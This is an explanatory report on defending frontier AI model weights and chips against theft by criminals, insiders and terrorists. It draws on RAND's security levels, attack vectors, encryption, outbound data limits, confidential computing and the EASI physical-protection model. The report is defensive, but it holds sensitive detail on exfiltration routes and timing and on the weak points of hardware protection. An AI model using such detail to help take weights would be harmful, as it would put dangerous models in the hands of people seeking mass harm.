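# Controlling physical access to frontier AI chips and model weights against misuse by non-state actors

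## What is being guarded, and against whom

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. The developer finds these weights by training the system, which repeatedly predicts what follows a stretch of text, measures its error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. The developer then freezes the weights. After that, anyone who has the file, suitable hardware and a description of the model's structure (which the file itself may reveal) can run the model.

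Customers of a commercial model don't have access to its weights file; they send requests over the internet, which the developer can filter, log or refuse. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, records that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A stolen copy runs without the developer's filters and logs. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and that protection is in the weights themselves, but a thief can weaken it by training the model further.

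### Training is expensive and running is cheap

Developers train and run AI models on AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Training splits one job across many chips. Each chip processes part of the data, and the chips must repeatedly combine their corrections to the model, so developers put them in a few large data centres and connect them with very fast cables. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one chip working for one year) and cited costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

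To run the finished model, an operator mainly needs enough chips to hold the weights in memory. RAND put the size of frontier models at the time in the terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip at the time, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs thirteen of them, which fit in two standard servers. RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. (RAND also gives this as $0.0065 per word, evidently meaning per thousand words.) At half a cent per thousand tokens, $10,000 buys about two billion tokens, or 1.5 billion words.

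So a small group that could never make a frontier model could still use one. The figures somewhat understate how many chips a thief would need. They date from 2024 and presumably reflect a supplier that keeps its chips busy serving many customers at once. Newer models also get part of their ability from what Bengio and colleagues call inference-time scaling, in which the model uses more computation per answer to work through intermediate steps first. A thief today might need dozens of chips rather than the thirteen that would once have been enough, which is still far fewer than the tens of thousands developers use for training.

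*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on how governments should handle very capable AI, describes most AI computing power as heavily concentrated in large data centres and adds that few companies can produce the GPUs that run frontier models. Most access therefore has to pass through these data centres and companies, which makes them chokepoints. The paper also reports a correlation above 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard benchmarks, and concludes that control over chips substantially limits what rogue actors can do. That holds for a group that wants to train its own model, but a thief who has stolen a model's weights can skip training, so the weights need their own protection.

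Developers' know-how is also worth stealing, though mainly for thieves with substantial resources. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the 2024 work, points out that whoever holds the weights can use the model at once, whereas a stolen training technique is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. It allows an exception that matters for small groups, which is that methods of improving a finished model that take few resources could let a few people strengthen one that anyone can download.

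### Who might try

Non-state attackers differ in what they want from a model. Criminals want money. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out nine models of AI-assisted crime, ranging from a lone amateur who defrauds businesses by email to syndicates that hold large companies to ransom. Any of these criminals would prefer a model that never refuses. Hobbyist hackers are often just curious. Disgruntled employees want to hurt their employer and are already inside the organization.

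Ideology motivates two different kinds of attacker. The first is the terrorist who wants mass casualties. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that, despite limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured over 5,000 with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The second is the employee who would publish the weights on principle, believing that everyone should have access to the technology or that AI systems ought to be free. This employee may not want to harm anyone, but publication cannot be undone and gives the model to everyone else on the list. A defender therefore has to treat the idealist and the curious hobbyist as seriously as the most dangerous people who could use what they publish.

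RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 report quoted above, provides a common scale for attackers' capabilities. Sella Nevo and five colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted operations into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The tiers classify operations rather than groups, so the same capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks at random and as OC3 when it picks a target and spends months on it. Each tier has a matching security level.

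| Tier | People and time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No tools in place, no access | SL1 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable security specialist, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own tools, no access | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced specialists, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider has access | SL3 |
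| OC4, leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, help from a state | SL4 |
| OC5, the top institutions, highest priority | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Access that a state has built up over decades | SL5 |

A system at SL1 can probably stop amateur attempts, at SL2 most opportunistic efforts by professionals, at SL3 crime syndicates or insiders, and at SL4 most standard operations by institutions such as the stronger intelligence agencies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that one could plausibly claim stops most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. Non-state actors make up OC1 to OC3, so SL3 is the natural target for a defender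 who worries about them and leaves defense against states to others.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the safety policies that AI developers publish, notes that RAND defines the attacker in numbers but doesn't quantify how "likely" a system must be to stop an attack. Developers could claim the same level for a system that stops 60% of attempts and one that stops 99%. The assessment also quotes a developer that promises security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", which is vague too. Even full SL2 would be a modest promise, because it doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

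OC3 is the most mixed tier. RAND grouped outside syndicates with insiders because a robust defence against either costs about the same. The measures overlap only in part, so SL3 includes both sets. RAND also lists well-resourced terrorist organisations under OC3, but it measures the tier in information-security specialists. People with experience of physical operations appear in the definitions only at OC4, so a group with weapons and vehicles but no hackers has no clear place on the scale.

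Later work has mostly extended RAND's. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the five tiers unchanged and add five parallel levels for protecting know-how. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses OC1 to OC3 to describe the criminals it considers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a way to move from SL3 towards SL4 by lengthening a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. RAND has since studied how nuclear, chemical and health-care regulators get companies to comply with security standards, with AI developers in mind.

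*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) comes closer to criticizing RAND's tiers, which measure an attacker's capacity to break in but not what the thief could do with the model afterwards. For a biological attack, the ability to use the model matters at least as much as the ability to steal it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has a separate scheme that rates individuals and groups on their skill in AI research, in training and adapting models, and in biology. According to the 2026 taxonomy, no standard analysis of attackers yet covered both weapons of mass destruction and cyber attacks.

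### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND researchers listed 38 ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, called attack vectors, and sorted them into nine categories. They then asked experts how likely a single operation by each tier of attacker was to succeed with each vector, and rounded the answers to a score from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (over 80 per cent). The last column of the table below counts the vectors that scored 4 or 5 for OC3, the most capable non-state attackers, which means a chance of success of about 60 per cent or better.

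| Category | Vectors | Example | Rated 4 or 5 for OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using flaws in software that nobody has updated | 2 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password | 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking its encryption | 0 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy | 0 |
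| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Planting code in machine-learning software | 3 |
| Hard-to-reach data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 0 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Leaving a small device on the premises | 1 |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising equipment the company buys | 2 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery or extortion | 2 |

Physical access is the largest category, with seven of the 38 attack vectors, but only one of them is among the thirteen best suited to a crime syndicate or an insider. That vector is placing portable devices, which scores 4. Direct physical access to sensitive systems and access to devices in other locations both score 3. The other four (getting past physical access controls, defeating hardware protection, armed break-in and military takeover) get the lowest score for every non-state tier. By these scores, an attacker without state backing would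 do better to try phishing than a physical break-in.

RAND warns that one open vector is usually enough to undo an organisation's security, so closing the seven physical ones achieves little while the other 31 stay open. But controlling access to a building also hinders some attacks in other categories. Someone who wants to carry data out of a network with no outside connection, or to plant a microphone, may well have to get into the building first, and so may someone who has taken a bribe. For both reasons, seven out of 38 is a poor measure of how much of the problem physical protection can solve.

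There is also reason for some doubt about the low scores. RAND treats a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", but that score covers any chance of success up to 20 per cent. If ten groups each made one independent attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 65 per cent. The scores also reflect attackers' willingness as well as their ability. An armed break-in may therefore rate low partly because criminals would rather not risk it, which is little reassurance against people who are ready to die. Finally, RAND reports that its experts disagreed widely about physical attacks, whereas they largely agreed about digital ones.

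The table also assumes that the victim is an average technology company at SL1, which is weaker than a serious AI developer ought to be. An attack counts as a success if it merely brings the thief closer to the weights, and a full theft would usually involve several such steps. The table is therefore best used to rank attacks against each other.

### The record so far

RAND found at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. It relies on two press reports. The Verge reported in March 2023 that Meta's language model LLaMA had leaked online, and GamesBeat reported in January 2024 that the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, had confirmed the leak of a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4. RAND does not say which case is the doubtful one, and neither of its brief accounts describes a forced entry.

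Two cases are too few to estimate a rate from, and both were easy to detect. A developer can see that its weights were stolen if the thief posts them online, but might never learn of the theft if a criminal group keeps a copy for its own use or sells it quietly. RAND makes a similar point about states, whose operations often run for years before anyone discovers them, and warns that estimates based only on detected attacks will be too low.

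Past losses of digital secrets show that taking a valuable file from a well-defended owner does not require the resources of an intelligence service. In 2022 Microsoft confirmed that the hacker group Lapsus$ had stolen source code from it, and in 2017 WikiLeaks said that it had obtained a trove of the CIA's hacking tools. Microsoft and the CIA had both invested heavily in security. Model weights that fill several terabytes are, however, harder to move unnoticed than source code.

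### The argument for denial

Hendrycks and colleagues give the fullest case for keeping chips and weights away from non-state actors. They expect deterrence to work between great powers, because a state that races for dominance in AI risks sabotage by its rivals. For what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, they propose limiting capabilities instead of relying on restraint. This report calls that approach denial, which means making an attack fail whether or not anyone has discouraged the attacker.

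The reason they give is that rogue actors are "less predictable". This is a weaker claim than saying that the threat of retaliation never restrains terrorists, but it may be enough, because a deterrent that works on most groups is inadequate if one undeterred group can do enormous damage. Two of their other arguments support this. First, they argue that attack has the advantage over defence in the fields that worry them most. A cure for an engineered pathogen would arrive long after the pathogen, which copies itself in the meantime, and the operators of power grids and water systems can leave known software flaws open for years. Second, they argue that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, and attackers who expect to stay unknown have less reason to fear retaliation.

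Denying physical access matters most against attackers who are hard to deter. These include the small number of people who want mass harm and do not care what happens to them, and idealists who think they have a duty to publish model weights, although even they might hesitate at a prison sentence. The threat of punishment can deter a ransomware gang, which wants money and would like to stay out of prison, or an employee with a career to lose.

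The paper models its proposals on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It proposes that governments track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, that developers protect weights as states protect weapon designs, and that AI companies screen for malicious use as DNA synthesis firms screen orders for known pathogens. The comparison with uranium works fairly well for chips, which are physical objects that few firms can make and an inspector can count. It works less well for weights, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and an inventory shows nothing missing. The paper also credits export controls with helping to make catastrophes with such weapons rare, but it doesn't separate the effect of the controls from the difficulty of making the weapons, and it predicts that AI will reduce that difficulty.

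They propose a defence that holds against well-resourced terrorist organisations and ideological insiders, which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. Protection against the strongest states, they argue, would take years and cause American companies to lose many of their foreign researchers. They accept the remaining risk because they think the public release of weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than theft by a rival power, which has its own reasons to keep them from terrorists. Anyone who doubts that a state would keep a stolen model to itself, or protect it from further theft, has grounds to ask for more than SL3.

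## Limiting where the weights exist and how they can leave

An AI developer usually has more than one copy of a model's weights. The cluster that trained the model holds some, every site that serves customers needs its own, and backups, research servers and business partners may hold more. RAND points out that a developer with otherwise comprehensive security can still lose its model through a less protected copy. The first step is therefore to reduce the number of copies, since each one that remains needs its own locks, keys, network limits and trusted staff.

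### Finding the copies and deleting most of them

A developer can't delete copies it doesn't know about, so it starts with an inventory.

| Where copies turn up | Why they are there | What to do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Training clusters | The cluster saves the model at intervals, so that a crash doesn't destroy months of work | Keep the last few saves and delete the rest when training ends |
| Serving sites | Chips must load the weights to answer customers | Serve from fewer sites |
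| Backups | They protect against accidents and sabotage | Keep a small fixed number, encrypted, with the keys elsewhere |
| Research servers and staff machines | Someone copied the file for an experiment | Delete them and move the work to a central system |
| Partners' premises | A cloud company or a large customer runs the model | Have the partner send requests instead, or hold it to the same protection |

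The search has to cover near-copies as well as exact duplicates. Engineers often make a smaller version of a model by storing each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, and RAND notes that 4-bit versions still perform decently. A version the developer trained further for one customer also contains nearly everything a thief wants, as does a copy saved during the last week of training.

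For each copy of the weights, the developer records the model version, the location, who can read it, where its encryption key is stored, why it is needed and until what date. The developer also names one person, rather than a department, as the owner, so that someone is personally responsible when the date passes. If the owner doesn't renew the copy by then, the developer deletes it. Ordinary deletion often leaves recoverable data on the disk and doesn't remove the backups. If the copy and its backups share an encryption key, destroying every instance of that key makes them all unreadable.

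RAND's rules on copies tighten with each security level. At SL2, the weights may be stored on servers but never on laptops. Researchers may make untracked copies, provided that the developer regularly searches its network for any that break the rules. At SL3, the weights may be kept in only a few centrally managed places. Several people, including a key executive, must approve each new full copy, and no more than 20 people can make one. Outside services may not access the weights, but a cloud provider may store them in a network reserved for sensitive data, on machines that no other customer shares.

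An inventory also makes decoys possible. RAND suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has a reason to open, so that any access raises an alarm. Many of the experts RAND consulted thought such decoys ineffective, and a decoy won't catch an insider who knows where the real file is.

### Encryption and custody of the keys

Encryption at rest scrambles a stored file so that only someone with the key, a short secret number, can read it. RAND expects at least 128-bit encryption at SL1, and 256-bit encryption with a dedicated key management system at SL2. Nobody can guess a 256-bit key, so someone who steals an encrypted drive from a rack or buys a discarded one gets nothing usable.

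Encrypting the weights moves the problem to the key. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on in conversation. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, and an employee could write it on a sticky note as 64 characters. A thief who copies an encrypted backup and later obtains the key has the model, so careless handling of the key removes the protection that the file's size provides.

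High-security organisations keep the keys to encrypted weights in separate hardware. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that generates keys and never releases its most important ones. It can hold a master key that unlocks the weight file's own key, so it doesn't need to decrypt terabytes itself, and it can use the master key only for a machine and a user that pass its checks. The people who run the storage should not also run the HSM, or a single dishonest administrator could get both the file and its key. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) suggests dividing secrets cryptographically, so that sensitive operations on the weights need two people. It also calls for every AI chip that handles the weights to have its own key store, which the host computer cannot read.

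At SL5, RAND also forbids any way of recovering a lost key. This prevents attackers from using a favored tactic, posing as a locked-out colleague to support staff. But one mistake can then destroy the only usable copy of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A developer that adopts this rule therefore needs a second copy, encrypted under a different key and also listed in the inventory.

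Encryption at rest protects the weights if drives, backups or shipments are stolen. It doesn't protect them once a server has decrypted them for use, or prevent theft by someone whose job includes reading the file.

### Weight enclaves and narrow interfaces

The standard by Thiergart and colleagues is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI developers. They designed it to defend against the strongest states, so most of it exceeds what is needed to defend against criminals, but its basic layout is also useful at lower security levels.

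The layout has two layers. The outer layer is an AI research network that has no connection to the internet but can join several sites over encrypted links. Inside it are the weight enclaves, each in a single building, which contain the only systems that handle the weights directly. Training, running and adjusting the model and studying its internal workings all happen there. An enclave runs only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside it. Researchers can try new code in the outer network, where a mistake or a malicious program can't reach the weights.

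This limits how developers can train. Enclaves in different buildings must not connect directly, and any transfer that exceeds an enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Chips training the same model must constantly combine their updates, so Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites may become infeasible. They mention one speculative workaround, which is to exchange updates once a day on drives carried between sites.

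RAND's SL3 rules apply a similar idea to individual staff. Even authorised users can't read the weights file and must work through software that performs particular tasks with the weights and returns only the results. A customer-facing service can accept text and return text. Researchers who want to train the model further can use two more functions. One runs their input through the model and returns the output, and the other takes the error in that output and returns the corrections for the input. RAND warns that a narrow interface needs careful review. For example, someone could copy the whole file by repeatedly calling a seemingly harmless function that returns one weight at a time.

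RAND acknowledges that much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their internals fails this test because it needs full access to the weights. RAND offers two ways to accommodate such work. The first is an isolated room where engineers can do anything with the weights but can't carry electronics in or out. The room's security relies on people being able to remember or write down very little, and RAND warns that hidden electronics may become harder to detect. The second option lets researchers run any code on a remote server but limits how much output they can take away.

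RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or impossible. RAND's SL3 figures are 100 people for the output-limited server and 50 for the isolated room. Narrow interfaces make the disagreement less important, because a person who can use the model but can't copy it is a much smaller risk.

### Outbound limits

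An outbound limit restricts how much data can leave a system in a given time. It works against weight theft because the weight file is much larger than most of the data that legitimately needs to leave. A 2-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second, 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, and 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

A thief may not need the whole file. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit version takes up 500 gigabytes. Many large models are also divided into parts that specialise in different inputs, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. The table shows how long it would take to copy out each version if the thief used the whole allowance without interruption.

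| Outbound limit | Whole file (2 TB) | 4-bit version (500 GB) | A quarter of the 4-bit version (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 50 GB per month | 40 months | 10 months | 2.5 months |
| 5% of the whole file per year | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

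RAND proposes the limits in the last two rows. The 5% limit applies at SL4 to all network connections out of the protected area combined. At SL5, RAND adds the monthly cap, which covers everything that leaves an isolated network, including discs and paper. For its output-limited server at SL3, RAND suggests limiting output to less than 1% of the weights per year. It also advises developers to assume that the useful part of the file is at most a tenth of the file's size.

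RAND also gives an example in which each approved researcher may take 1 gigabyte of output per month, with perhaps 50 accounts at most. One dishonest researcher would need more than ten years to remove even the 125-gigabyte version. An intruder who took over all 50 accounts could take 50 gigabytes per month and finish in about ten weeks. That monthly total also far exceeds RAND's suggested limit of 1% per year for a model of this size, so a developer should cap total output as well as each researcher's output.

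The right limit depends on how quickly the developer would notice a theft. RAND's OC3 attackers can spend several months on an operation, so a limit of 1 megabit per second gives little protection without monitoring. With good monitoring, the same limit might give the security team days or weeks to find and stop the leak.

Hardware should enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls the computers can change a software setting but can't make a slow cable carry more data. Thiergart and colleagues make the same argument and add that a physical cap still holds when nobody detects the attempt. The cap has to cover every line out of the building. Limiting the main network does little if the separate management network, which technicians use to restart and repair machines, has its own fast connection. IAPS distinguishes between these two networks and also warns of covert channels, which carry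 data by means that nobody intended for communication.

A limit on outgoing data also restricts the answers sent to customers. For a 2-terabyte model, RAND's 5% limit is about 25 kilobits per second. At four or five characters per token, that is roughly 700 tokens per second of plain text for the whole site, far too little for a popular commercial service. This probably explains much of what RAND calls a "heated debate" among its experts. Some thought output limits extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

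Each side may be right about a different kind of system. A research cluster can often manage with a tight limit, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest staying under it by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer out, combining results, and processing bulky data inside the enclave. They admit that the method fails if the outputs aren't much smaller than the weights, and they don't specify exact thresholds. A site that serves millions of customers needs a looser limit and has to rely more on narrow interfaces and on monitoring for unusual traffic.

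### Portable drives

The same 2-terabyte file fits on a pocket-sized drive. With a fast enough port and drive, copying it takes about as long as sending it over the 10-gigabit connection, and the thief can then carry out a file that a 5% outbound limit would have held back for 20 years. A network limit therefore fails unless the developer also controls portable media and storage hardware.

Controlling the ports is the simplest part. At SL3, RAND recommends that developers block unapproved devices from USB ports and search thoroughly for unauthorised devices about once a month. At SL4, it recommends that they remove the ports or fill them with epoxy, take out wireless hardware, and ban phones, laptops and memory sticks in and near the protected area. By RAND's scores, planting an unauthorised device is a non-state attacker's best physical method, so the searches deserve attention even though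 they are dull.

Some data has to leave on physical media. For SL5, RAND recommends media that hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, which is 20 gigabytes for a 2-terabyte model. It suggests optical discs. An ordinary DVD holds 4.7 gigabytes, so a thief would need more than 400 of them to take the whole file.

Technicians regularly replace failed server drives, which may still hold readable data. The developer should record every drive by serial number, encrypt it, and destroy it on site when it fails, with a second person checking. Thiergart and colleagues propose that enclaves exchange weights on encrypted drives. Those drives would be among the most valuable items to leave the building, so their keys should travel separately.

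### Confidential computing

Encryption at rest protects the weights only while they are stored, because a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. On an ordinary server, an administrator or an intruder with full control of the machine can then read them from memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment.

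The weights arrive encrypted. Before receiving the decryption key, the chip proves its identity and which software it is running by signing a statement with a secret that the manufacturer built into it. This step is called attestation. If the statement matches what the developer approved, the key goes to the protected area, which decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out only the answer. The rest of the computer, including its operating system, never has access to the decrypted weights.

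The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing would be a major improvement, although RAND judged in 2024 that the versions for AI chips were not yet ready for production. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it fourth in importance among the priorities for AI security. Major cloud companies and chipmakers now sell it, but the paper describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. The industry has no common format for attestation, and security teams have trouble investigating suspected break-ins to the protected area because they can't look inside it.

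Commercial versions of confidential computing protect against someone who controls the computer's software, but not against someone who attacks the hardware. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips had no protection against physical attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues found in 2026 that commercial suppliers still excluded such attacks from the threats they design for. Suppliers probably exclude them because protection would be expensive. The weights must exist in readable form somewhere while the chip calculates, so keeping out a person with tools and time would require protecting the processor, its memory and the connections between chips. That would make the equipment harder to build, cool and repair, and suppliers can reasonably assume that their customers lock the server room. Academic researchers have since defeated several commercial versions through physical access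 to the server.

Confidential computing therefore limits the people who can steal the weights to those who can get physical access to the machines, including technicians, cleaners who find a misplaced key, and anyone who can bribe either. Locks and trustworthy staff matter more once a developer adopts it, because it closes the easier routes to the weights.

It may also encourage developers to make more copies. Gekker and colleagues count it as an advantage that a developer could run its model on customers' own servers or an internet provider's equipment while keeping control of the weights. But each installation puts a copy in a building someone else guards, where the excluded attack is easiest. If a model could help terrorists, its developer should refuse these arrangements until the hardware can resist physical tampering.

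### Weight modules and secure inference data centres

Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module that would resist such a person. This sealed device would store the weights and do all the calculation itself. It would support only the operations needed to run a model, with no operating system or general-purpose instructions. One section of its memory would hold the weights, which could be written only once and never read out. Another would hold the questions, intermediate results and answers, and fixed pathways would keep the weights from crossing into it. A separate monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations, and the device would erase its secrets if it detected tampering.

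The idea is to protect the whole model the way an HSM protects only keys. RAND recommended something similar in 2024 but said it knew of no existing version. Such a module is much harder to build than an HSM because the sealed box has to contain something close to a complete AI chip. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years, and they expect the complete module to be several years from production.

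The module's owners would give up a lot of flexibility. The version that Gekker and colleagues describe runs finished models but can't train new ones, and a model with an unusual structure might need a new chip. RAND's version would allow limited further training but would have a more complicated interface to defend. Engineers couldn't look inside the module to find a fault, and every update to its built-in software would have to preserve the attestation that outsiders rely on. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming to keep the loss of speed below 10%. Even a perfect module wouldn't stop a customer from collecting the model's answers and training an imitation on them.

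RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) applies similar thinking to an entire building, a site that runs finished models at SL5. The design strictly divides the system into separate parts and connects them with data diodes, hardware links that let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the design of the most critical components meets its specification. They would also leave out every feature the site doesn't need.

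In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable. It now says that proven technology is enough to build such a centre today. The centre's narrower purpose explains at least part of the change. Its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access rule it out for most commercial services and for research that changes the software every day. RAND recommends the centre for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND also calls for detailed design and prototypes, so the claim that the centre can be built is still an engineering judgement, untested at full scale.

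A developer worried mainly about criminals and insiders can act before the modules or the special data centres are available. Deleting spare copies, moving keys into an HSM, blocking ports and capping outbound traffic together remove most of the easy ways to take the weights, and all use equipment available now. The modules and data centres make more sense for a model so dangerous that its owner also has to worry about states, or for one that has to run in a building its owner doesn't control.

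### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commit to

Gekker and colleagues report that all three companies support confidential computing, with different degrees of commitment. OpenAI has called for extending it to AI chips, and Anthropic has published a joint white paper on systems that would use it to run models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which matches a model's protection to its dangers, specifies confidential computing for the company's highest-risk models.

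Google's statement is the most useful of these to outsiders, because they can ask whether a particular model belongs in the highest-risk group and whether the protection is running. OpenAI's call for better hardware doesn't oblige it to do anything, and Anthropic's white paper doesn't necessarily commit the company to using the design it describes. Still, Gekker and colleagues say that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring confidential computing to the systems that serve customers.

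The same paper says that safety policies require stronger controls, possibly including confidential computing, for models rated ASL-4 or above on Anthropic's scale of model risk. It says these controls are meant to stop sophisticated attackers, insiders and people who compromise suppliers. Commercial confidential computing can't stop all of them, because an insider may be able to reach the hardware. A commitment that outsiders could check would state which models it covers, the most capable attacker it should stop, whether attackers include employees, and how many copies of the weights may exist.

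How a company classifies an attacker also affects what it does after a breach. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government. If weights are stolen, a lone attacker is a stronger reason to notify the authorities, because a lone thief is more likely than a state to publish them.

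Developers also have no finished official standard to measure themselves against. IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres and asked NIST, the American standards agency, to write one. NIST released its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) in July as an initial public draft. It analyses threats and security gaps and makes basic recommendations.

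## Securing the building

Commercial confidential computing doesn't protect the weights from someone who can physically tamper with the server, so a developer also needs a building that keeps attackers out. An intruder with power tools can get through most doors in minutes, and any wall can eventually be breached, so security engineers use walls, doors and locks to delay intruders until guards arrive.

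The usual method for working out how much time is enough comes from nuclear sites. Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook, *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, defines a physical protection system as the people, procedures and equipment that protect assets against theft, sabotage and other attacks. The system has to detect intruders, delay them, and bring a response force to the spot before they finish. The International Atomic Energy Agency's recommendations on protecting nuclear material, INFCIRC/225, rely on the same three functions and call for stronger protection where a theft would do more harm. Guards may also discourage some people from trying, but Garcia sees little value in deterrence as a way to secure an asset, according to *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013).

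### Detect, delay, respond

Delaying intruders only helps after someone has noticed them. If burglars spend a whole night cutting through a wall that no sensor covers, the guards gain no time to respond, and thicker steel wouldn't change that. A sensor on the outer face of the wall would alert the guards when the cutting began, giving them the whole night to respond.

Besides a sensor, detection also requires someone to decide whether a person or a fox set off the alarm, and to get a message to the guards. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a simple way to combine these steps, called EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption). Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, described a version that ran on a programmable pocket calculator. In Garcia's appendix on the *EASI Model*, the chance of a useful alarm is the chance of detecting the intruders multiplied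 by the chance that the message gets through. The final result is the probability of interruption, which Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* defines as the probability that the response force arrives before the intruders have completed their task.

At a hypothetical site, intruders must pass a fence, an outer door and a vault door to reach the servers. The table assumes that every alarm reaches the guards.

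| Where the sensor is | Chance of detection | Time the intruders still need | Guards arrive in 300 seconds | Guards arrive in 360 seconds | Guards arrive in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 390 seconds | In time | In time | Too late |
| Outer door | 0.8 | 330 seconds | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Vault | 0.9 | 180 seconds | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| **Chance of interruption** | | | **0.9** | **0.5** | **0** |

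Guards who need 300 seconds to arrive are in time if either the fence sensor or the door sensor detects the intruders. The chance that both miss is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, so the chance of interruption is 0.9. The vault sensor is the best on the site, but its alarm comes too late to help. If the guards take one minute longer, the door alarm also comes too late, and the chance of interruption falls to 0.5, the fence sensor's chance of detection. Guards who need 15 minutes never arrive in time, however good the sensors are.

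The critical detection point is the last place where an alarm still leaves guards enough time to stop intruders. In a framework for nuclear sites, Tsvetkov finds this point for each scenario and calculates the probability that guards alerted there would take longer to respond than the intruders need to finish.

A developer can use this calculation to decide where to spend money. If the guards take 360 seconds to respond, installing locked steel cages around the racks to delay intruders by another minute would again give the guards enough time to act on an alarm at the outer door, raising the chance of interruption from 0.5 to 0.9. A barrier in front of the fence that adds the same delay would leave the chance at 0.5, because intruders would cross it before being detected. A perfect vault sensor would not raise it either.

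Intruders' and guards' times vary, so the full EASI calculation uses an average and a spread for each time. If every time in the example has a standard deviation of 30 per cent of its average, guards who take 300 seconds on average have about a 0.64 chance of interrupting the intruders, instead of 0.9. Most of the drop comes from the outer door, where an alarm leaves only 30 seconds to spare, which a guard coming from the far end of the site easily uses up.

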